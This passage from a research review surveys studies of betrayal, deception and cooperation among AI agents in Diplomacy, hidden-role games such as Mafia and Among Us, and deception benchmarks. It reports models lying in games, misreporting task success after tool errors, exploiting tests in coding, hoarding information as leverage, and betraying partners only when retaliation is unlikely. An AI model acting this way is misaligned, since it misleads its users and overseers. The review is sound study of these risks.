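- In the Mutual Proposal protocol, two agents can agree not to attack each other on the next turn. An agent simulates that turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if its own estimated chance of winning is higher with it.
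- In the Propose-Choose protocol, two agents agree on exactly what each will do next turn. Each agent may propose one plan to every other player, but can choose only one of the plans that involve it. A plan takes effect if both sides choose it.

In the second protocol, agents score a plan by multiplying the two players' gains, each measured against what that player could expect without the plan. A plan that raises both players' chances of winning by 4 percentage points scores 16. A plan that raises one player's chance by 7 points and the other's by 2 scores 14, although its total gain is larger. This rule, known as the Nash bargaining solution, favors balanced plans that a partner is likely to accept.

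When agreements were binding, agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. With simple peace agreements, they won up to 56% more often.

### When to break an agreement

Kramár and colleagues then made agreements non-binding and added three kinds of agent that break them. All three used the same networks to choose and evaluate moves, so they differed only in how they decided whether to keep an agreement.

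| Agent | When it breaks an agreement |
|---|---|
| Simple Deviator | Whenever its preferred move happens to conflict with one |
| Conditional Deviator | Whenever breaking it looks better after one turn |
| Learned Deviator | Once the gain is large and the partners are in a poor position to retaliate |

The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the agreement. It simulates the next turn for many possible moves, then compares the best move that breaks the agreement with the best one that keeps it. It breaks the agreement if that gives it a higher estimated chance of winning. This is the same single step of reasoning that A takes in the majority game. Against agents that always kept their agreements and never responded to betrayal, this one step was enough for Conditional Deviators to win two to three times as often.

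The researchers then gave the honest agents two ways to respond. Some refused to make any further agreements with a traitor for the rest of the game, a form of the ostracism that Ueshima and colleagues studied. This greatly reduced the traitors' advantage and sometimes removed it. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, went on to attack the traitor's prospects. They chose the move with the highest value of

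own chance of winning − traitor's chance of winning.

Suppose one move leaves the punisher and the traitor each with a 20% chance of winning, and another leaves the punisher with 18% and the traitor with 10%. Subtracting the traitor's chance from the punisher's gives the first move a score of 0 and the second a score of 8, so the punisher gives up two percentage points to lower the traitor's chance by ten. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than Sanctioning Agents did.

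The Learned Deviator is more careful. It keeps every agreement until two estimates meet set thresholds, then behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The first estimate is the immediate gain from betrayal. The second is the danger of retaliation, which is the smaller of two numbers: the strongest partner's chance of winning, and the combined chance of everyone except that partner and the deviator. The danger is low if the partner is weak, or if the partner is the only serious rival left and so already has good reason to attack.

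The researchers tuned the two thresholds by trying many combinations against six Sanctioning Agents. With the best settings, the Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its agreements under the first protocol and 99.7% under the second. In the few games where it betrayed someone, it waited until turn 82 on average under the first protocol, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53.1% of those games, but this overstates the benefit of betrayal, because the agent betrayed only when its position was already favorable. Over all games, it won 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents under the first protocol and 1.0% more often under the second.

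Better forecasts of retaliation made betrayal much rarer but profitable again. The Learned Deviator would look almost perfectly honest if judged by how few promises it broke, even though its strategy was to betray when it was safe to do so. Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defections followed a similar pattern.

This result depends on the other players' willingness to punish. Kramár and colleagues programmed the Sanctioning Agents to punish, and found that when punishment was costly, an agent could gain by no longer punishing. In a two-player game, the victim bears that cost alone and also gets the benefit. With seven players, everyone gains from a weaker traitor, so each would rather leave the punishing to someone else. They describe a population of punishers as only close to an equilibrium, and suggest that repeated games against the same opponents might make it more stable.

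### How Cicero won

Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in 2022, plays Diplomacy while negotiating in ordinary English. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league, and press reports credited it with skill in negotiation and trickery. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this success came from its messages.

In the first experiment, copies of Cicero played one another in 180 games, with three of the seven copies able to send messages. In some games the messages were normal, in others only those about moves got through, and in the rest the program sent random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained 0.2 supply centers over random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Copies of one program may need to talk less than different players do, since they already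 plan alike, but the result suggests that Cicero relied mainly on tactics.

The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It also averaged more supply centers than the human players did with each of the seven countries.

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured persuasion by recording each player's planned moves before negotiation. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the receiver made a suggested move that was not in its original plan. They counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move and then did something else.

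| Sender and receiver | Successful attempts at persuasion | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero won most of the games, but it was less persuasive than its human opponents and apparently broke fewer promises. The finding about promises is uncertain because about half of the broken commitments that the researchers' software flagged were false alarms. The software also counted honest changes of plan as broken commitments if a player forgot to mention them. Some of Cicero's broken commitments may be of this kind, because it bases its messages on the moves it is planning at the time.

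The players also distrusted Cicero, judging 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They knew that a program was taking part and became better at identifying it as each game went on. Their suspicion may partly explain why Cicero was weak at persuasion. Players also labeled their own lies, and 273 of the 318 went to Cicero. They lied in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and about 2.0% of their messages to one another.

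Cicero shows that an agent can become very good at winning a game of alliances through better tactics, without becoming especially good at deceit.

### Agent Island and the votes of the eliminated

Language models now play games in which talking and voting are the only moves. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk privately in pairs, make speeches to the group and vote in secret to eliminate one player. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two.

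The study covered 999 games and 49 models. It gave each model a skill rating, and a model's chance of winning is its rating divided by the total for all seven players. GPT-5.5 had the highest rating at 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex at 2.86. Against six opponents rated 1, GPT-5.5 would win about 48% of games and GPT-5.2 about 34%, compared with 14% if all seven players were equal. GPT-5.5 actually won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%.

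Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same developer, so success in this game seems to rise with general capability. But winning is not a measure of betrayal, because a player needs votes from players it helped to remove. Murphy notes that aggressive play can help a player survive the early rounds but later make it lose the final vote. A model could earn a high score by betraying allies skillfully, by treating them well, or by persuading them afterwards that it had been fair.

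A game that Murphy reproduces in part shows how hard these are to tell apart. Two players agreed in the first round not to vote against each other and renewed the pact in the third. By then one of them, XTFR, had a similar agreement with another player, PXBB. These three were the last players left, which made the fifth round a majority game. XTFR had to vote against one of its two partners and joined PXBB in removing its original ally. XTFR then told the eliminated players that this vote proved it put principle above loyalty, but they chose PXBB, who had voted the same way.

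The rules forced XTFR to turn on someone, so its vote alone is weak evidence of a tendency to betray. It had also said in advance that it might vote against a partner who was evasive or inconsistent. To judge whether it exploited its ally, an observer would need to know whether it ever meant to keep the pact.

In the final vote, models were also 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer. OpenAI's models showed the strongest preference, at 15.7 points. Eleven of the 49 models were OpenAI's, which may have helped GPT-5.5 a little. This preference is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's whole lead, because models from other developers also voted for OpenAI finalists about 61% of the time. Murphy adds that the models received no reward for winning, so they might behave differently when more is at stake.

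### Counting betrayals in the Elimination Game

Lech Mazur's earlier *Elimination Game Benchmark* tries to count betrayals directly. Eight language models talk in public and in private pairs and vote each other out until two remain, and then the eliminated players choose the winner. Besides skill ratings, Mazur charts how often each model betrays a partner from a private chat and how often its partners betray it.

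Such a rate can include votes that broke no promise, because a private chat may not contain one. Chance also produces more betrayals late in the game. A model that votes at random and has one chat partner will vote against that partner one time in seven when eight players are left, and half the time when three are left. A model that usually reaches the last rounds can therefore have a higher betrayal rate than one that leaves early, even if neither model's votes depend on who its partners are. A fair comparison would set each model's rate against the rate that random voting would produce at the same stage.

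The March 2025 ratings cover models that are now old. GPT-4.5 Preview came first with 6.68. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 6.66 when allowed to reason at length, and scored 6.03 without the extra reasoning. The uncertainty on each rating is about 0.3, so reasoning probably helped, but not by much. The reasoning model o1 came ninth, well behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came third without reasoning at length.

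The models' stated reasons for their votes suggest why skill at forming alliances doesn't always help. Mazur summarizes several cases in which models turned on a partner because it was becoming too influential. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, dropped its closest ally as "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". Some models went out in the first round because their early efforts to build alliances made them look dangerous. In the final vote, the eliminated players often rejected finalists whom they saw as self-serving. An agent that is visibly good at this game can become a target, so playing well partly means hiding that ability.

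The logs contain many openly deceptive messages. *A Game of Bots* quotes one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet keeps an alliance secret while giving another player a false impression to influence its vote. The example shows that the model could plan a deception in early 2025, but not how often it did so, because language models were asked to pick out the scariest messages from a sample of about 100.

Agent Island tested newer models but did not report how often they betrayed their partners. Murphy has published its logs, which include the private messages and the reasons for each vote, so other researchers could count broken agreements and check whether they become more common as skill rises.

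## Lying and lie detection by language models in hidden-role games

In Agent Island and the Elimination Game, a player can win while keeping its promises, but in hidden-role games some players have to deceive the others to win. The best known of these games is Mafia, also called Werewolf, which Dimitry Davidoff developed in 1986. A few players secretly belong to the mafia and know one another, while the rest know only their own role. Each night, the mafia kills someone, and each day the survivors talk and vote one player out. The majority wins by voting out the whole mafia, and the mafia wins once it makes up half of the survivors. The video game Among Us is much like Mafia but set on a spaceship, where "crewmates" do chores while "impostors" pretend to do them and kill crewmates when nobody is looking.

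A mafioso who admits its role almost always loses, so these games measure how well a model deceives when its role requires it, but show little about how inclined it is to deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, accept that winning their game requires deception, but consider it a good proxy for situations where deceiving helps an agent reach its goals. They gave their models only the rules and objectives, while Curvo (2025), in *The Traitors*, explicitly told the deceiving players to deceive. The rules already make lying the obvious way to win, so this difference in prompts matters less than it might seem.

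The games test how well a model carries out deception, not whether it can discover the strategy for itself. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think models have probably read about Among Us in training and know that deceiving helps. A lie in these games also isn't exploitative because, like a bluff in poker, it doesn't reduce the players' joint gain.

### Better killers and better detectives in 2023

O'Gara (2023), in *Hoodwinked*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Players search a house for the key to escape, but one of them is a killer. After each murder, the survivors each make a statement and then vote on whom to banish. O'Gara used four OpenAI models, all long out of date. They were GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in order from weakest to strongest on standard benchmarks. The table shows how often the players banished the killer, with 50 or 100 games for each combination.

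| Innocent players | Ada as killer | Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

O'Gara made 24 comparisons, each between two killer models facing the same innocent players. The more advanced model escaped banishment more often in 18 of them. On average, players banished the less advanced killer in 51% of games and the more advanced one in 36%. The improvement was uneven, however. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than the two GPT-3 models, Ada and Curie, in all 16 comparisons between them. In the other eight, between Curie and Ada or between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the more advanced model did better only twice.

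More advanced killers seem to have talked better rather than killed more carefully. They waited longer before their first murder, but they committed about as many murders per game as less advanced killers (1.40, against 1.38), and about the same share of their murders had a witness (20%, against 21%). The difference was clearest among players who had not seen the murder and had to rely on the discussion. They voted against the more advanced killer less often in 19 of the 24 comparisons (79%). Among eyewitnesses, the more advanced killer did better in only 55% of comparisons.

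Discussion could mislead even eyewitnesses. When GPT-3 Curie played every role, eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% with one. But discussion helped the other players more than it hurt the eyewitnesses, and the share of games in which players banished the killer rose from 33% to 55%.

The same table shows that the innocent players also improved with more advanced models, although O'Gara emphasizes deception. Against the same killer, more advanced innocent players had a higher banishment rate in 20 of 24 comparisons. On average, killers using the two later models were banished about 27 percentage points less often than those using the GPT-3 models, while innocent players using the later models banished the killer about 23 points more often. These improvements largely cancelled out. When every player was a copy of the same model, the banishment rates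 were 32%, 56%, 43% and 26%, with no clear trend. Banishment rates don't measure lie detection alone, because innocent players must also share what they saw.

### Vague answers and bold lies

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) examined the language of 1,100 Among Us games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors. They sorted deceptive statements into types that psychologists use for human conversation, such as falsification (stating something untrue) and equivocation (staying vague or hedging).

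Most of the deception was equivocation, and outright falsehoods were rare. Agents deceived more when others pressured them, but deception had no reliable link to winning, perhaps because impostors won most of the games anyway. The number of impostors strongly affected the result. Crews did better when their discussions led them to eject someone, but the amount of talk hardly mattered.

Every agent in this study ran on Llama 3.2, an older model that Meta released in 2024, so the results don't show how deception changes as models improve. A more capable model might lie more boldly or use vagueness more effectively.

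A Werewolf tournament that Foaster ran with seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced bolder lies. In one game, Kimi-K2 was a werewolf and accidentally named the player the werewolves had attacked the night before. Only the werewolves and the witch, a villager who can save a victim, could have known this. When challenged, Kimi-K2 claimed to be the witch, noting in its private reasoning that the real witch might stay silent to avoid exposing herself. The lie kept it in the game for a while, but the real witch later killed it with her one dose of poison. Foaster chose this game as an illustration, so it shows that the model could improvise a risky lie but not how often it did.

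Studies of dialogue also miss deception by action, such as pretending to do a chore. *Lies We Can See* (2026) puts Among Us into a three-dimensional world to study deception by both words and movement.

### Are models harder to catch than people?

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with 28 played by people recruited online. Each GPT-4o agent could decide when to speak, as people do in a group chat. GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcripts, without being told anyone's role, and predicted which two players were mafia. It did this several times per game, each time with the transcript cut off after a different day.

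| Result | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Detector named at least one mafioso | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Detector named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models blended in better than people and so deceived more effectively, but the evidence is weak. The first row shows a difference of 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points even if every transcript came from a different game. Random guessing also succeeds slightly more often in the human games, which had fewer players. The detector beat guessing by 14.5 points on the models' games and 18.3 points on the people's, a difference of less than 4 points. By the fourth day, the detector did better on the models' games instead, naming at least one mafioso in 78% of them and in 62.5% of the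 people's, although only 17 games lasted that long.

The two sets of transcripts also differed greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, compared with six for people's, and the models sent nearly four times as many messages per game. A detector might find it harder to identify the mafia in a long, uniform transcript even if the models were no better at lying than people. An older language model is also an imperfect substitute for human players, who might notice different things.

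### What a relative rating can hide

Researchers who compare many models usually give them ratings like those of chess players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used the Elo system for this, with one rating for deceiving (from games as an impostor) and one for detecting (from games as a crewmate). Every rating starts at 1,500. If an impostor has rating R and the crewmates' average is C, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

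1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400)).

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and this expected chance. An impostor rated 1,600 against crewmates averaging 1,500 has an expected chance of 64%, so it gains about 11.5 points for a win and loses about 20.5 for a loss.

This formula depends only on the gap between the ratings, so an impostor rated 1,800 against crewmates averaging 1,700 also has a 64% chance of winning. If every model became better at both lying and detecting lies, win rates and ratings could all stay the same. A new model may also get a high deception rating because the pool contains many older crewmates that it fools easily. Crewmates from its own generation might catch it as often as the older crewmates caught older impostors. So a rising deception rating doesn't show that lies are becoming harder to catch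 unless detection is measured as well.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso measured both deception and detection in 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They used 18 models that were popular in April 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models had higher deception ratings but not higher detection ratings. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning had especially high deception ratings, while smaller and simpler models detected deception about as well as the leading ones. The researchers took this as a sign that frontier progress was improving deception but not detection.

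This is the strongest evidence that the two skills grow at different speeds, but the design of the game may exaggerate the difference. Models filled the seven seats at random, so a crewmate usually shared its team with four others and an impostor with only one. If a team's strength is the average of its members' skill, a model that is 100 points better than its teammates raises an impostor team by 50 points but a crew by only 20. The same improvement in skill would then change crewmates' results less, and their ratings would look flatter because the formula compares each player with the opposing team without adjusting for teammates.

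Crewmates can also win by finishing their chores, so a model's detection rating partly measures how efficiently it does them. In a separate set of 400 games between Llama 3.3 and the smaller Phi-4, Llama 3.3 did better as impostor and Phi-4 did better as crewmate. This result fits the researchers' view, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

A developer may be able to detect lies that other players miss, because it can monitor its model's internal activity and they can't. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Phi-4, using examples in which the model was told to pretend to be honest or dishonest. Given one deceptive and one honest output from the game, the classifier identified the deceptive one more than 95% of the time. The researchers caution that it may have picked up signs of a player's role rather than of deception itself.

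### When one model plays every role

Some studies use the same model for every player, which makes it hard to tell whether lies succeed because the liar is skilled or because the listeners are gullible. Curvo ran ten games with each of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Each game had three traitors, who knew one another, and seven "faithful" players who had to find them.

| Model in every seat | Traitors who survived | Faithful players' votes that named a traitor |
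|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |

After the first night, a faithful player who voted at random among the other eight survivors would name a traitor 37.5% of the time. GPT-4o's faithful players did much worse, so something in the discussion was steering them towards innocent players. Curvo suggests that GPT-4o was both better at deceiving and easier to deceive, and that deception may improve faster than detection. But the same results would follow if GPT-4o were an average liar and a very poor detector. To tell these explanations apart, Curvo would have needed to pair GPT-4o's traitors with another model's faithful players. Curvo describes the runs as a proof of concept, and ten games per model is too few for firm conclusions.

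*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the hypothesis that deception improves faster than detection. In its 100 games of Werewolf, the werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. After every statement, the speaker recorded whether the statement was deceptive, and the other players made their own judgments. They were right 52% of the time.

The 52% figure is poor evidence of whether the models could spot a werewolf's lies, because the labels are doubtful. In the paper's detailed results, speakers called 69.4% of their own statements deceptive, so a listener that called every statement deceptive would have been right 69.4% of the time. Villagers, who have little to hide, labeled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, and werewolves labeled 56 of 74. The models seem to have counted ordinary caution as deception. The abstract gives very different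 figures, with 7,320 statements and a deception rate of 31% for werewolves.

### Separating the skills

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, simplified Mafia so that each role needs a different skill. Their game, Mini-Mafia, starts with one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote. The mafioso has to deceive, the detective has to share what it knows, and the remaining villager has to decide which of them to believe.

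Costa and Vicente model the mafioso's chance of winning, p, with a score for each player:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(m − d))).

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If m is one unit below d, raising v from 1 to 2 lowers the mafioso's chance of winning from about 27% to 12%. If m is one unit above d, the same increase in v raises that chance from 73% to 88%. So v measures sensitivity to persuasion, which helps the villager only if the detective is more persuasive than the mafioso. As with Elo ratings, adding the same amount to m and d doesn't change the win probability, so the formula cannot show whether liars and truth-tellers have both improved.

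The researchers tested ten models from 2025 or earlier in 14,000 games and found no consistent advantage for larger ones. As a villager, the small model Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model on general benchmarks, did so 50.6% of the time, which was no better than chance and worse than models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Another small model, GPT-5 Mini, was the best detective and shared its information in the first round 99.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, the worst detective, did not reveal its role at all in 69.9% of games.

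Claude Sonnet 4's low score may not come only from failing to detect lies. In one game that Costa and Vicente reproduce, it wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted to arrest her. It may have changed its mind, or it may have voted for the player it trusted instead of the one it suspected. Small details of the setup also affected the results, with detectives winning about 7 percentage points more often when they spoke last.

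### Does detection keep up?

The largest and newest comparison, from September 2026, gives less support to the idea that detection lags behind lying. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had eight models play 31,472 games of Werewolf. The models, selected in February 2026, included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each game had two werewolves and six villagers, including a seer, who could investigate a player each night, and a doctor, who could protect one.

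The researchers compared models within each role, because an overall win rate depends on how often a model happens to draw the easier side. If villagers usually win 57% of games, for example, a 50% win rate is above average for a werewolf but below average for a villager.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash came first and second at Werewolf, and both had an advantage as villagers as well as werewolves, so the strongest models weren't better only at deceiving. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Other models' performance varied by role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were weak as seers, apparently because they had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion. Success at Werewolf didn't carry over to every game involving bluffing, since Gemini 3 Pro lost money at poker.

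Game Arena compares models released around the same time rather than following progress over the years, so it does not directly contradict the trend that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found. But it shows that detection can vary with a model's overall strength, at least in a game where villagers have more ways to gather evidence.

The rules also affect whether liars or detectors win more often. Before the main tournament, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats under different rules, with 500 games for each version. Villagers won 73.4% of games under the standard rules, which let the seer reveal its role at once and the doctor protect it every night. When the researchers stopped the doctor from protecting itself or the same player two nights running, made tied votes eliminate nobody and rotated the speaking and voting order, villagers won only 56.7%. Because the same model played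 both versions, a high win rate for werewolves, such as the 70% in Agarwal and colleagues' games, is not enough to show that models are better at lying than at detecting lies.

Extra reasoning may still help deceivers more than it helps their opponents. Clocktower Radio, a public leaderboard for another hidden-role game, lists GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings. At the low setting, it won 70% of its games on the good team and 44% on the evil team. At the medium setting, it won 76% and 63%. The gain was larger on the evil team, but the model played only 64 games at the low setting and 82 at the medium, split between the two teams, so chance could explain much of the difference.

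A direct test would repeat the *Hoodwinked* experiments with several generations of recent models, pairing every liar with every group of detectors under the same rules. The most recent models in these comparisons date from spring 2026, and the leading laboratories have since released stronger ones. It is still unknown whether lying or lie detection is improving faster in those newer models.

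## Whether more capable models choose to exploit

The fourth premise of the argument for yes is that nothing in an agent's training or values stops it from exploiting others. Lies in hidden-role games reveal little about this premise. Testing it requires tasks in which a model can withhold, cheat or deceive but doesn't have to. Researchers also need to check that a model that behaves well is capable of behaving badly.

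### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed every selfish reason not to cooperate. Ten copies of the same model worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The researchers spread 100 pieces of information among the agents, and a public directory listed who held each piece. Each agent always had two tasks, each of which needed four specific pieces. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and they kept a copy of whatever they sent. An agent earned $10,000 for each task it submitted and nothing for helping others, but the researchers instructed all ten to cooperate and maximize the whole system's revenue.

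The best policy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as you can. Each pair of tasks then takes two rounds, so ten agents can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in a game. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204. The table shows the results for eight language models from 2025 as percentages of that average.

| Model | Model does everything | Software sends all requests | Software answers all requests |
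|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The last two columns are from tests meant to separate willingness to help from skill. In one, software sends all the requests, so a team that still does badly is probably withholding information. In the other, software answers all the requests, and poor results probably mean that the agents are failing to ask for the right pieces or to submit finished tasks. By this measure, o3 could do the work but was unwilling to help, while GPT-4.1 mini did badly on both tests.

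The agents' private notes support this reading of o3. A search for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage found them in 39.3% of o3's notes but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it would have lost nothing by sharing it. When the researchers paid agents $1,000 for each piece of information they sent, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100.

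However, the test does not fully separate willingness from skill. o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17% when software sent the requests, yet only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases, and it still answered about 77% of requests. It submitted only 61% of the tasks it had all the pieces for, compared with 95% when it sent its own requests. The extra messages may have confused it. o3 submitted only 43% of such tasks in the same condition, so poor execution probably explains part of its low score too.

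Yadav and colleagues compared models' cooperative performance with their general capability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.16. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are consistent with a strong relationship in either direction, or none. Only a correlation stronger than about 0.71 in either direction would have been statistically significant. o3 cooperated less than the weaker o3-mini, which shows that a more capable model can cooperate less but not that more capable models tend to, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

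An agent gains nothing by withholding information in this game, so withholding it isn't exploitative. Some models may still have treated the task as a contest. Hiding the other agents' revenues, along with some other messages and notes, raised GPT-5 mini's output by 49% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

### Deception with and without an inducement

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in October 2026 on tasks where deception could make an agent look more successful. In one example, a tool returns an error message saying that a file does not exist, and the agent must then report on the download. An agent that claims success cannot be doing so out of ignorance, because it has just seen the error.

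The benchmark has 1,532 tasks, each in two versions with the same facts and tools. The neutral version contains only routine instructions. The other adds an inducement of one of four kinds:

- pressure, such as a warning that the agent may be replaced if it misses a deadline;
- incentive, such as a reward or a higher ranking;
- opportunity, such as a system that checks only whether an attachment is present;
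- conflict, such as a department that wants to keep its original conclusion despite new evidence.

Claude Fable 5 judged whether each agent had deceived anyone, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' verdicts in 97 of 100 sampled cases. The table shows deception rates for five of the nine models, first without an inducement and then with one.

| Model | Using tools and reporting results | Coding | Long tasks |
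|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% → 67% | 13% → 28% | 55% → 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19% → 78% | 7% → 44% | 51% → 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |

Inducements increased deception in all nine models and all three kinds of task. Xu and colleagues measured capability with a separate benchmark for each kind of task and found no single relationship between capability and deception. More capable models tended to deceive less when using tools and slightly more when coding. In the long tasks, five of the nine models deceived in at least 94% of cases under inducement, leaving little room for capability to make a difference.

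Claude Opus 5 deceived less than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 when using tools, but more than twice as often when coding. Deception in coding often means exploiting the tests that check the code, which takes programming skill, so a weaker model might deceive less only because it lacks that skill. Skill cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's larger model deceived half as often as its smaller one in coding.

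Some of the inducements also resemble orders. An agent that keeps a department's original conclusion may be following instructions too closely rather than seeking an advantage. In that case, a model that follows instructions better could deceive more often.

Recognizing an inducement can make a model more honest. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool tasks with one kind of inducement, an incentive, and then added three other kinds one at a time. As the number of inducements rose from one to four, the model's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The researchers suggest that several inducements together made the manipulation obvious. Noticing manipulation therefore seems to have protected this model from crude attempts, but an ordinary incentive still led it to deceive in more than half of the tasks.

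### Reasoning before choosing

Giving a model time to reason is one of the easiest ways to improve its performance, and several experiments have found that it also makes models less generous. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game in which four players can contribute to a shared fund that is doubled and split equally. A player who contributes a dollar gets 50 cents back, and each of the other three players also gets 50 cents.

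GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered immediately, but in only 33% when it worked through 15 steps first. It wrote these steps itself, and in an example that Li and Shirado describe, the last one was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The content of the steps may therefore have mattered as well as their number.

Li and Shirado then compared four developers' models with and without built-in reasoning, all of which are now far out of date. Each model played every game in 100 separate trials, with one game per trial against an unfamiliar partner or group.

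| Models, without and with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Reasoning may simply have helped the models see that defecting yields a higher payoff in a single round. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with reasoning as without it. This is also the cleanest comparison, because the other pairs consist of separate models that may differ in more than reasoning.

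o1 also punished less than GPT-4o in most of the punishment games. In 59% of trials, o1 paid to punish someone who had mistreated a third party, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 avoided anything that cost it money for others' benefit, rather than becoming more aggressive.

When four models played the public goods game for ten rounds, o1 exploited GPT-4o in mixed groups, earning more by letting GPT-4o contribute, but GPT-4o then contributed less and less. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. The players did not know how many rounds there would be, so o1 had reason to protect future cooperation, but it mostly failed to.

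Yadav and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues that also found that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning made one model more cooperative in this kind of game.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), language-model agents share a resource that they can exhaust. Yadav and colleagues report that agents in that study managed the resource more sustainably when prompts encouraged universalization, or asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Considering the group's future gives an agent a reason to take less than it would if it considered only its earnings from the next move.

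### Which habits training keeps

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts at a task. If misleading the grader earns a higher score, training can strengthen deception without anyone intending it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes under selection. Let z be 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the weight that training gives the attempt. Then

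change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w + transmission term,

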